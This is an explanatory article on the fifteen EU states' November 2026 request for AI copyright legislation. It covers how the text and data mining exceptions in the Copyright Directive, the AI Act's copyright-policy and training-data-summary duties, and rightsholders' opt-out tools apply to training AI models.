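# The fifteen EU states' call for AI copyright law and the copyright duties in the EU AI Act

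## Which EU rules already govern the use of copyrighted works to train AI?

In November 2026 Germany and fourteen other European Union member states asked the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to propose a law strengthening copyright in response to artificial intelligence (AI). Companies train AI models on large amounts of text, images, sound and video, and novelists, newspapers, record labels and others own the rights to much of this material. The EU already has two laws on the subject. The Copyright Directive of 2019 (Directive (EU) 2019/790) sets out when people may copy works for automated analysis without permission. The AI Act of 2024 (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data.

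These laws serve different purposes, and much of the argument over the fifteen states' request depends on the difference. Copyright law determines whether a particular act of copying is lawful, and it lets the rightsholder (the author, performer, publisher or other owner of the right) sue when it isn't. The AI Act doesn't change which copying is lawful. It adds duties, enforced by the Commission, for companies that want to supply AI models in the EU.

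### Why training involves copying

Copyright reserves certain acts to the rightsholder, but reading a work and learning from it are not among them. The reserved act that matters most for AI training is reproduction, the making of copies. Training usually requires copying content into a data set, formatting it, and processing it during training and testing, according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2025).

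The preamble to *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) notes that data analysis in general can involve copying, for example when an analyst "normalises" data by converting it into a uniform format. If no exception covers the copying, the analyst needs the rightsholder's authorisation. Some analysis needs no authorisation because it uses only bare facts, which nobody owns, or because it makes only temporary copies that a 2001 exception already allows. That exception is hard to apply to a training set that a developer stores and reuses.

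Maciej Szpunar is an Advocate General at the EU's highest court, a legal adviser who recommends an answer before the judges decide. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he concluded on 3 November that using protected works to train a large language model involves acts of reproduction. So a developer who trains in the EU needs either permission or an exception.

### What the Copyright Directive allows

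Articles 3 and 4 of the directive each contain an exception for text and data mining, defined as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form". Because a directive works through national law, every member state had to write both exceptions into its own copyright statute.

Article 3 covers universities, non-profit research institutes, public libraries, museums and similar bodies when they mine text and data for scientific research. They may copy anything they can lawfully access, for example through a subscription or on the open web, and may keep the copies under suitable security to verify their results later. Rightsholders cannot opt out of this exception. They also cannot block it by contract or with technical locks, according to *Articles 3-4*, a guide by White and Bogataj Jančič. The guide sets out the views of LIBER and Communia, two organisations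 that took part in the debate over how to implement the directive.

Companies can rely on Article 3 only to a limited extent. A research body may work with private partners and use their technology, but it no longer counts as a research organisation if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

Commercial developers therefore look to Article 4, which anyone may use for any kind of mining. The legal scholars Margoni and Kretschmer note that it entered the draft quite late, after the Dutch delegation proposed it, and that its only major difference from Article 3 is its wider range of beneficiaries. Article 4 also overrides the rights in computer programs, which Article 3 does not mention. This smaller difference matters for AI because models train on a great deal of code.

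Article 4 has two conditions. The developer must have lawful access to the work, which includes works that anyone can read online but would not include a pirated copy. The rightsholder must also not have opted out, which means having "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner". For online material, that requires a machine-readable signal. A rightsholder who does nothing has in effect allowed the mining, but opting out lets them refuse permission or charge for it.

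Neither article provides for payment. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council told member states not to provide compensation for uses under the mining "exceptions", a plural that covers both articles. They expected minimal harm to rightsholders because the exception was "limited to entities carrying out scientific research", but that limit applies only to Article 3. They gave no comparable reason why a company that copies millions of works for a commercial product should pay nothing.

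Both exceptions are also limited to copying works and extracting material from databases, and neither allows anyone to show the works to the public. If a chatbot repeats a news article to its users, a court has to judge that separately from the training.

### Does Article 4 cover generative AI at all?

Lawyers disagree about whether the directive covers the training of generative AI. It dates from April 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, and refers to analysis that yields "patterns, trends and correlations". One can argue that training fits this description because a model extracts statistical patterns from its data. The contrary argument is that the model then produces text or images of its own. The European Parliament complained in a March 2026 resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, that such output competes directly with the work of human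 creators, and called for clarification of the legal conditions for training.

Competition matters legally because of the three-step test, which limits every exception in the directive. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. If training produces substitutes for the works used, the second and third steps look difficult to pass.

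On the other hand, the AI Act requires AI companies to respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, which would be odd if Article 4 had no bearing on training. This is decent evidence that lawmakers in 2024 assumed Article 4 had a bearing on training, but their assumption does not settle what the directive means.

The Court of Justice of the European Union had a chance to resolve the matter in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs web portals in Hungary, sued Google in Budapest, alleging among other things that Google had trained its Gemini models on the portals' articles. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer those two. According to the Court's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante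 el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he saw no evidence that Google had used the articles for training, and he did not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, which is the kind of use the publishers' special right protects against.

Szpunar still addressed the substance. He found that the three-step test gave no reason to read the mining exception differently, since he saw neither a conflict with normal exploitation nor unreasonable prejudice to rightsholders. This suggests that Article 4 covers training, which would favour developers. But an Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, which has yet to give judgment. If the Court follows his advice on admissibility, this case will not produce a binding EU answer, and national courts will continue to decide the question themselves. That would give the states at least one good reason to want legislation.

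### Which models and companies the AI Act covers

The AI Act is a law about putting AI on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) restates in its preamble that the Act aims to improve how the internal market functions and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly, without national statutes. Copyright matters here because, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain, developers often train large models on vast amounts of data, which may include protected content.

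The copyright duties fall only on providers of general-purpose AI models. Such a model, in the Act's definition, "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can serve as a component in many different products. The models behind chatbots are the obvious example. Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission uses a rule of thumb with two parts:

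- The developer spent more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) on training the model. This is about what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large amount of data.
- The model can generate text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

The threshold is low, a hundredth of the 10^25 operations above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. But the Act's definition takes precedence over the rule of thumb. In an example from the guidelines, a model that generates music and lyrics from text prompts can pass both parts of the test and still fall outside the definition if making music is all it does well. Its developer would then owe neither a copyright policy nor a training-data summary under the AI Act, however many songs the model was trained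 on. The Copyright Directive would still apply to the copying. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them.

*Article 3* of the amended AI Act, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, "whether for payment or free of charge". Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes offering the model as a download or cloud service, giving other companies' software access to it, and building it into an app. A company can be a provider wherever it is based.

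A firm that adapts somebody else's model usually does not become a provider. The Commission treats it as one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, but even then the firm only has to document its own changes and the new training data.

### The two copyright duties

Both duties are in Article 53(1) of the Act. Point (c) requires a provider to have "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights". The policy must in particular "identify and comply with" opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Point (d) requires the provider to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The summary must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The quotations come from the European Commission's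 *Article 53*, which follows the consolidated law of 27 July 2026.

Point (c) requires the provider to organise itself to comply with existing copyright law, with whatever uncertainties that law contains. It creates no new right for authors, so if Article 4 of the Copyright Directive allows a company to train on a work for free, point (c) does not make the company pay. Point (d) requires only disclosure, and the template largely determines what counts as "sufficiently detailed".

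The copyright policy and the training-data summary are compulsory for all providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, including non-profit groups that give their models away. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its parameters and architecture, do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply it to companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk.

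### When the duties apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages. For providers of general-purpose models, three dates matter:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply. Providers of models that reach the EU market from this date must comply. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers, including fines. |
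| 2 August 2027 | Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply by this date. |

The states made their request about three months after the Commission gained its powers and nine months before the deadline for older models. Many disputes are about these older models. The complaint by Like Company, for example, concerns answers Gemini gave between June 2023 and May 2024. Google has until August 2027 to bring the models behind those answers into line with the Act, so rightsholders may have to wait until then for a summary of the models' training data.

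The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change these dates. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), its most significant change was to defer the rules for many "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers and schools use. Those rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the amendment into account, still lists August 2025 for the duties on general-purpose models and August 2026 for enforcement. The amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* also keeps August 2027 for the older models.

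The Commission proposed the Omnibus, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council then negotiated and adopted it. Nearly all EU legislation must start with a Commission proposal. Governments can ask for a new law but normally cannot propose one, so the fifteen states addressed their request to the Commission.

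## What did the fifteen states ask for in November 2026?

The fifteen states' culture ministers made the request in a joint statement, which Germany presented in Brussels on 20 November 2026 at a meeting of the Council of the EU. National governments vote on legislation in the Council, which meets in different line-ups for different subjects. This meeting was for culture and media ministers. According to Ministerul Culturii's *Comunicat de presă* (2026), a press release from Romania's culture ministry, Germany presented the statement under "any other business". Governments use that part of the agenda to raise a subject and hear what others think, without a vote, so the statement is the position of the states that signed it and not of the Council.

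The two fullest press accounts are Schlinger (2026), *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*, in a German music trade magazine, and Hesse (2026), *KI und Urheberrecht*, on a German technology site. Neither reproduces the statement or names all fifteen signatories. Both rely largely on what the German government announced that day, so it takes care to separate what the states asked for together from what Wolfram Weimer, Germany's minister of state for culture, added.

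### The joint request and Weimer's own demands

| Demand | Who made it, according to the press |
|---|---|
| A legislative proposal as soon as possible | The fifteen states (Schlinger, Hesse) |
| Appropriate payment for authors and other rightsholders | The fifteen states (Hesse); Weimer's office (Schlinger) |
| More transparency about training data | Weimer (Hesse) |
| Better ways to enforce existing copyright | Weimer (Hesse) |
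| Continued lawful access to protected works for AI companies | Apparently Weimer (Hesse) |
| Fair conditions of competition | Weimer (Schlinger) |

The request for legislation is the best documented of these. A third German report, *15 EU-Staaten wollen Urheberrecht an KI-Zeitalter anpassen* (2026), describes it in nearly the same words.

The states probably also asked for payment for the use of creative work, but the evidence for this is a little weaker. Hesse presents it as something the participating states want. Schlinger quotes Weimer's office, which called the initiative an important step towards European rules that could ensure appropriate payment. That may describe where the process could lead rather than a demand in the statement. Weimer himself said more bluntly that creative diversity "must not be a free raw material for the AI industry" and that whoever uses creative work must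 pay appropriately for it.

Several of the demands could mean quite different things in law. On lawful access, Weimer may want AI companies to keep their freedom to mine text and data under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive but pay for it, for instance through a fee for relying on the exception. Or he may mean access under a licence, in which case companies would lose some of the freedom they arguably have now. AI companies would much prefer the first reading, but it is unclear from the press accounts which one he intends.

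A new law could also improve enforcement without improving pay, or the reverse. If a company ignores an author's opt-out, the author already has a claim, and the difficulty is finding out about the copying and proving it. An author who never opted out has no claim to payment if Article 4 covers AI training, even with proof of the copying.

On transparency, Weimer presumably wants something more detailed than the AI Act's training-data summary, or something individual rightsholders can use, but the press accounts give no specifics.

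They also report no remark about the AI Act in the joint statement. The closest available evidence is a note that eight states, including Germany, had sent to the same group of ministers six months earlier. The Council of the EU's *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (2026) quotes the European Parliament's view that the Act "cannot be complete without robust protection of copyright and related rights", though the eight states don't criticise the Act in their own words. On that view, the Act's copyright duties are worth having but depend on copyright law to be effective. The November signatories probably agreed, since they asked for a copyright law.

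### Which states signed

The press accounts name six of the fifteen. Schlinger lists Germany, Austria, France, the Netherlands and Spain, and Hesse adds Poland. Romania spoke in support at the meeting. Its culture ministry asked for "real transparency" about the use of protected works in training, and for a fair balance between protecting creators and supporting innovation. The ministry said it was backing a German initiative, but did not say it had signed it.

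Reports also differ on the number of states. On 17 November, three days before the ministers met, Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) put the number at eleven, including Germany. By the day of the meeting there were fifteen, most likely because four more governments had joined.

A third count is harder to explain. On 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), drawing on the news agency AFP, reported that thirteen countries had, at Germany's initiative, called for a revision of EU copyright rules to make AI companies pay creators. If this refers to the November statement, either somebody miscounted or two states withdrew, and none of the other reports mentions a withdrawal. It could well refer to something else, because an obligation to pay is more specific than a request to strengthen copyright. By 27 November the German government had also proposed its own European payment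 model, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026). Thirteen states may have supported a text closer to that proposal, but this is a guess.

Culture ministers had discussed AI and copyright at least twice before, in May 2025 and May 2026, each time because a smaller group of states had put it on the agenda. The table compares the three groups.

| State | May 2025 (four states) | May 2026 (eight states) | November 2026 (fifteen states) |
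|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Signed | Signed | Named in the press |
| Germany, Austria | – | Signed | Named in the press |
| France | Spoke in support | – | Named in the press |
| Netherlands, Poland | – | – | Named in the press |
| Portugal | Signed | Signed | Unknown |
| Estonia, Greece, Slovakia, Slovenia | – | Signed | Unknown |
| Hungary, Italy | Signed | – | Unknown |

Three of the eight states from May 2026 definitely signed again in November. If the other five did too, that accounts for eleven of the fifteen. The remaining four appear in neither the press reports nor the earlier list.

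France, the EU's second most populous country, was the most interesting addition to the states requesting legislation in November. *AI and Copyright* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported in May that France had barely taken part in the ministers' debate and that its culture minister was absent, while Spain and Germany pressed for an ambitious revision of copyright law. A year earlier, France had at least spoken in favour of the four-state note.

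### How the demand grew

The Council's presidency rotates among governments every six months, and the holder decides much of what the Council works on. In 2024 the presidency collected governments' views on AI and copyright through the Council of the EU's *Policy questionnaire on the relationship between generative Artificial Intelligence and copyright* (2024).

The four states that raised the subject in May 2025 were Hungary, Italy, Portugal and Spain. According to the Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2025), the title of their note called for "safeguarding copyright and related rights and ensuring transparency under the AI Act". The Act's duties on general-purpose models were due to start three months later, and these governments evidently still hoped those duties would bring transparency.

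#### The Danish questionnaire

Denmark held the presidency in the second half of 2025 and sent governments a new questionnaire on the press publishers' special right under Article 15 of the Copyright Directive and on licensing for AI. Denmark reported the results in December, in the Council of the EU's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025). A majority of the governments that replied called for "immediate further action" on AI and copyright. A few preferred caution about new measures on transparency and licensing.

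The Danish paper doesn't give the number of replies or list the states on each side, so readers can't tell how large the majority was or whether it matches the fifteen states. Still, governments were more eager for action on AI licensing than on two other ideas that would help the creative industries. About half expressed no wish for further action on the press publishers' right, and most were cautious about a new EU right protecting performers' likeness.

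"Action" need not mean legislation, however. The Danish government listed seven possible changes:

1. Legislation on the copyright-related acts involved in training a model, distributing it and generating output.
2. Licensing terms that the whole EU recognises.
3. Enforcement tools, and an infrastructure for collective licensing.
4. A duty on AI providers to build systems that reject prompts and avoid outputs that may lead to infringement.
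5. Transparency measures that complement the AI Act.
6. Collective licensing for particular sectors, or standard licences and "smart contracts" (agreements that software carries out automatically) to make individual deals easier.
7. A rebuttable presumption of use, meaning that a court would assume a developer had used protected works unless the developer showed otherwise.

Some of these options would need a new law. A presumption of use changes how courts treat evidence, so the Commission can't introduce one through guidance, but standard licences could come from the industries themselves. The paper gives no figures for how many governments favoured each option, so the majority for "action" could include both states that want a presumption of use and states that would be satisfied with a model contract.

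The list gives some idea of what Weimer's demands might look like in practice. Options 3 and 7 would make it easier to enforce existing rights, option 5 goes beyond the AI Act on transparency, and options 2, 3 and 6 are ways to get more works licensed and paid for. The concern for access also appears in the earlier Danish paper, which says that creators should receive proper remuneration while AI developers "of all sizes" keep competitive access to high-quality data. If every developer must negotiate with thousands of rightsholders, small developers are at a disadvantage because the largest companies can best afford to do so.

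Governments also told Denmark that they were unsure which acts in training, distributing and using a model fall under copyright law. The Danish government wrote that this uncertainty was holding back the licensing market. That seems plausible, since a company has little reason to pay for permission it may not need.

#### Parliament's resolution

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI with 460 votes in favour, almost two thirds of its 720 seats. The resolution grew out of a committee report led by the German member Axel Voss, the *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. In the resolution, Parliament accused generative AI providers of widespread copyright violations and asked for an additional legal framework on licensing.

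The vote was on an "own-initiative" resolution, which Parliament uses to state an opinion on a subject of its choosing. The resolution has political weight, but it doesn't change copyright law, and the Commission doesn't have to act on it. The EU treaties also let Parliament formally request legislation by a majority of all its members, and the Commission must then give reasons if it refuses. Parliament uses a different procedure for such requests. But Parliament and the Council would both have to approve any new copyright law, and the Commission can see from the size of this majority that a proposal would have many supporters in Parliament.

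#### The note by eight states

Two months later Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain sent their note to the culture ministers. Much of it quotes Parliament's resolution, including the accusation that AI providers ignore opt-outs, use pirated sources and fail to seek licences. The eight states did not make these accusations themselves. They asked only for "a thorough assessment of the EU copyright legislative framework" and an exchange of views on which proposals to take forward.

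Ministers went further than the note in their debate on 12 May. According to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI*, Spain's culture minister, Ernest Urtasun, wanted to clarify the scope of Article 4 and the conditions under which companies may train generative models on protected works, and to make the models more transparent. Portugal also asked for fair payment for rightsholders. Latvia thought the current rules did not deal with generative models, and Croatia wanted a "fast and targeted" revision of EU legislation. All the states that spoke supported the Spanish approach.

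This support had no formal effect. The Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2026) record only that the Council "took note" of the information from the eight states.

Between May and November, the request changed from an assessment of the law to a proposal for a new one. Clarifying the existing law might have become less attractive to states that want creators to be paid. If judges adopt the view of Article 4 in Advocate General Szpunar's opinion of 3 November, its scope will become clearer, in AI companies' favour, and governments that want a different result will have to change the text. But no press account connects the opinion with the joint statement, and Germany was probably gathering support well before Szpunar delivered his opinion.

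### How the Commission and others responded

Collecting societies, which license works and collect payment on behalf of many rightsholders, welcomed the November statement. GESAC, their European umbrella organisation, called it "a strong signal" and saw growing recognition that creators need legislation to secure their rights and pay, Schlinger reports. GESAC (2026) had also welcomed the ministers' debate in May and thanked Spain for bringing the issue to the Council. Tobias Holzmüller, head of the German music collecting society GEMA, said Europe was finally making progress on legislation against the "theft" of copyrighted content by AI. That was premature, because the Commission had not proposed any legislation, and lawyers dispute whether training on works without a licence is unlawful.

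The Commission gave the states its most detailed answer in the May debate. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, told ministers that the Commission was well aware that creators had difficulty controlling the use of their works and getting fair payment. The Commission was looking closely at several parts of the Copyright Directive, including the mining exception and the provisions on remuneration, and she was "willing to consider new measures", Agence Europe reported. The answer was friendly but committed the Commission to very little. Press accounts of the November meeting mention no reply from the Commission to the new request.

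Meanwhile, the Commission has been reviewing the directive. Its public consultation drew 432 responses, according to Initiative Urheberrecht's *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright*. The Commission also plans to present an AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors in the first quarter of 2027. It could use the strategy to announce a law, but it could equally offer only funding and voluntary schemes, so the fifteen states had reason to speak up before it decided.

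Fifteen governments would be enough for the Council to formally request a proposal from the Commission. Under the EU treaties, such a request needs a simple majority, which is fourteen of the 27 member states. The Commission may refuse, but it must explain why. The fifteen states instead put their statement under "any other business", a weaker step that commits neither the Council nor the Commission to anything.

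Fifteen is also the minimum number of states needed to pass most EU laws in the Council, if they represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The six states that the press names have nearly 60%. If the other five signatories of the May note are among the remaining nine, the group probably also meets the population threshold, but only narrowly. Italy's position would then matter a good deal, because its support would make the margin comfortable.

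Counting signatures may overstate the support for an actual law. Culture ministers speak for the part of government closest to authors and artists, but in many countries another ministry leads on copyright, such as the justice ministry in Germany. Ministers for the economy or digital affairs may worry more about the costs to AI developers, and they will also have a say before a government votes. Agreeing that copyright needs strengthening is also much easier than agreeing on who pays whom, and how much. The Danish questionnaire found majority support for action, but also seven different ideas of what that action might be.

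Schlinger, Hesse and the Romanian ministry mention no state that has publicly opposed the November statement. The governments that urged caution in 2025 remain unnamed. They have had little reason to object so far because, as Hesse points out, the initiative by itself creates no new duties for AI companies.

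## What must a provider's copyright policy do about opt-outs?

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a provider's copyright policy to "identify and comply with" opt-outs. For that to work, the rightsholder has to declare that companies may not mine a work. A crawler, the program that visits web pages and copies their content, then has to detect the declaration, and the provider has to leave the work out of its training data or get permission to use it.

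The Act requires providers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, but it doesn't require them to guarantee that every opted-out work is excluded. If a crawler misses one badly written opt-out, the provider may have infringed copyright without breaching the AI Act. The Act also doesn't list which kinds of opt-out a crawler must recognise, and people disagree about what "state-of-the-art technologies" or a machine-readable signal means for an actual website.

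### Opt-outs for a web address and opt-outs for a work

The most common tool is robots.txt, a text file in a format dating from 1994 that a website's owner places at a standard address on the site. It names crawlers and lists the pages each may not visit. A newspaper can, for example, admit Google's search crawler and turn away GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. *Update on AI & Copyright*, a position paper by the German digital industry association Bitkom, favours robots.txt but concedes that the file can only allow or refuse access.

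Site owners also have to keep up with the names of new crawlers. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a simpler method that lets site owners refuse AI training by every crawler at once by adding a few lines to robots.txt. All four have committed to support it by 2027, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026).

Rightsholders can put an opt-out in other places too. Metadata is information stored inside a file, such as the photographer's name in an image, and several metadata standards have a field for refusing AI training. Many websites state a refusal in their terms and conditions, in ordinary sentences. The Commission has also studied a registry, where rightsholders would record opt-outs in a database. What happens when somebody copies the work to another site differs between these tools:

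| Tool | What the opt-out is tied to | After somebody copies the work to another site |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A web address | The opt-out stays behind |
| Website terms | A web address | The opt-out stays behind |
| Metadata | A file | The opt-out travels along, unless somebody strips it out |
| Registry with digital fingerprints | A work | A provider that checks the registry can still recognise the copy |

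Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive lets rightsholders reserve the use of their *works*, which suggests that an opt-out should hold wherever the work appears. But the dominant opt-out tool is a website's robots.txt file, which is controlled by whoever runs the site, often not the rightsholder. An illustrator who sells through an agency depends on the agency to refuse crawlers, and an author whose publisher posts a sample chapter depends on the publisher.

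### What happens to a photographer who opts out in 2026

Suppose that in 2026 a photographer adds an opt-out to the robots.txt file of their personal website. An AI company crawled the site in 2023 and kept the photos. Copies are also on the website of a music festival that paid for them, and on the blog of a fan who used them without paying.

The duty helps most with future crawls of the photographer's personal website. A provider with a proper policy sets its crawler to read robots.txt and skip the photos, including any added later.

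The duty has little effect on models that the company has already trained. The photographer hadn't opted out in 2023, so the copying was lawful if Article 4 covers AI training. Article 53(1)(c) doesn't require a provider to withdraw or retrain a model because somebody opts out later. Whether the company owes the photographer money for the 2023 copies is a separate question.

The hardest question is whether the company can train a new model in 2027 on copies it collected in 2023, before the photographer opted out. Article 4(2) favours the company, because it allows copies to be kept for as long as the mining requires. But training usually involves making new copies, and the photographer can argue that each of them needs an exception that no longer applies. I find nothing in the wording of Article 4(3) that rules this argument out, and it looks the better one for a new training run, though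 the Court of Justice has not ruled on it. Even if the photographer is right, a company that trains from its own archive has no technical reason to revisit the website, so it may never see the opt-out. A careful policy would therefore include a new check for opt-outs before each training run.

The personal website's robots.txt file has no effect on the festival's site. The photographer can ask the festival to refuse crawlers, but the festival may prefer to stay visible to them. The fan's copy on the blog is unlawful, so Article 4 should not cover mining it, but a crawler cannot easily distinguish a licensed photo from an unlicensed one. Embedding an opt-out in the photos' metadata before releasing them might have helped on both sites. But many websites strip metadata when they compress images, and the opt-out works only if the provider's software looks for it.

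The photographer has one other remedy. Bitkom points out that rightsholders can ask operators to delete their works from public datasets such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on. Deletion keeps the photos from future users of the archive, but companies that downloaded it earlier still have them.

### What counts as machine-readable

In the leading case on opt-outs, another photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a German non-profit group for AI research, for copyright infringement. LAION had built a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions. It had downloaded one of his photos from the website of a stock photo agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*

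The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in 2024 under Article 3, the research exception, which allows no opt-out. It also suggested that the agency's terms might count as machine-readable, since large language models can process ordinary text. On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court upheld the ruling but rejected that suggestion. It held that Article 4 also covered LAION's copying, because the agency had not validly opted out.

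According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, the appeal court's test requires that software be able to interpret the opt-out, not just read its text, and exclude the content automatically. The agency's terms failed partly because they never mentioned text and data mining, so software would have had to work out whether the ban on downloading included it.

The court applied this test to the technology of late 2021, when LAION made its copy. Language models that could reliably interpret a website's terms were not widely available then. A developer that ignored the same terms in 2026 would be in a much weaker position, and a company that sells such models would struggle to argue that software can't understand terms written in English. It could argue more convincingly that the difficulty is scale, because terms often sit on a separate page, exist in dozens of languages and apply to only some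 of a site's content. LAION itself argued on appeal that software must be able to find, understand and classify a restriction without risk of error.

The ruling is also narrow. LAION used an existing model to check whether Kneschke's photo matched its description, and did not train a model on the photo. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the court saw no need to decide whether the later training of generative models meets the conditions of Germany's version of Article 4. The case has since gone to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

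Courts in other countries have used different tests. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court required an opt-out that automated systems can detect and process in practice, which is close to the Hamburg approach. In October 2025 Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court accepted a prohibition on a company's public data policy web page. Neither case concerned AI training, but a rightsholder who relies on a plain-language prohibition could win in Copenhagen and lose in Amsterdam. A robots.txt entry is safer, and adding a plain-language prohibition as well does no harm.

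### The Commission's list of accepted protocols

Even machine-readable opt-outs come in many formats. In September 2025 Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, launched an extension of robots.txt with separate settings for AI training, AI answers and search. That December a group of mostly American publishers released Really Simple Licensing, which directs crawlers to a file with licensing terms and prices. The second part of *LAION Round 2* also describes two protocols written specifically for Article 4(3), and two broader standards for media files that include opt-out fields. Each format has its own vocabulary, so a crawler built for one may be unable to read another. A website may also use two formats that contradict each other.

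The Commission is trying to decide which machine-readable opt-out protocols providers must respect. It ran a consultation from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols*. The Commission asked how widely used and how suitable each protocol was, according to IPTC, a media standards body that took part. The results covered seven protocols and showed strong disagreement, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. The Commission held a workshop on 2 June 2026 and published a summary about a week later.

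The Commission plans to publish a list of generally agreed protocols at the end of this process and to review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. In October 2026, Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free licences, still complained in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was "no agreed standard". It also found it hard to determine a work's copyright status and comply with the existing mechanisms.

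Technology companies worry that the list of opt-out protocols will be too long or too specific to Europe. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, a post on an industry-backed policy site, urges the Commission to avoid "flawed opt-outs" and support international standards instead. Bitkom says that every additional channel makes compliance more expensive, especially for small firms. The point about cost is fair, since a large company can more easily pay engineers to support seven protocols than a start-up can. But a list containing only robots.txt would leave out every opt-out tied to a work, so the photographer's pictures on the festival's website would remain available.

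A list would give both sides more certainty, but it wouldn't settle the law. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), a reply to the resolution of March 2026, accepts that the Court of Justice has the final say on what Article 4(3) means. A court could therefore uphold an opt-out in a format that isn't on the list, so a provider that satisfies the AI Office could still lose a copyright case.

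The AI companies may also establish their own standard before an official one is agreed. The proposal that the four companies backed in October has no official standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote it and submitted it as an individual draft, which anyone may do, and the IETF receives more than 1,000 of those a year. The IETF's own working group on AI preferences has worked on the issue for nearly two years and has two drafts that are further along. But Cooper expects that support from the largest search and AI companies could make Kelley's version the standard in practice, whatever the IETF decides.

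That would probably be an improvement for website owners, who could refuse training by all cooperating crawlers in one place. But the opt-out would still be tied to a web address and would cover only training, while many publishers now worry as much about chatbots that fetch their articles live to answer a question. The proposal includes no matching way to allow search but refuse AI training, which Cooper finds notable because two of its backers control almost the entire search market. The courts may give publishers some help with live answers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Advocate General Szpunar concluded that a chatbot can infringe press publishers' rights if it gets around a paywall or a block on bots.

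### Proposals for a European register

A register could help where web-based opt-outs fail. In its March resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to assess tools for excluding works from AI training in a small number of standard formats, and proposed the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) as the "trusted intermediary" to manage the register. It also wanted the system to be cheap and simple to join, and to leave earlier opt-outs valid.

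The Commission had already ordered a feasibility study, with an estimated budget of €300,000 according to the Publications Office of the EU. The researchers reviewed documents, interviewed stakeholders, ran a survey and held a workshop. Out-Law News quotes their finding that current opt-outs are "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented and, in many cases, insufficiently effective in practice". They also found that developers receive contradictory signals when they process web-scale data.

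Their proposed solution uses digital fingerprints, which are short codes that software computes from a work's content, such as the patterns in an image. The software can then recognise a copy without relying on a label. In July 2026 the study concluded that an EU-wide register was technically feasible. It recommended a pilot with a central search tool, linked to the industry or national bodies that would handle registrations (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*).

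This would help the photographer. A provider could compare the festival's copy with the register and recognise the picture. It could also check its 2023 archive against the register before training again, which would solve much of the problem of late opt-outs. Both depend on providers using the register, so the Commission would need to add it to the list of accepted protocols or get lawmakers to require its use.

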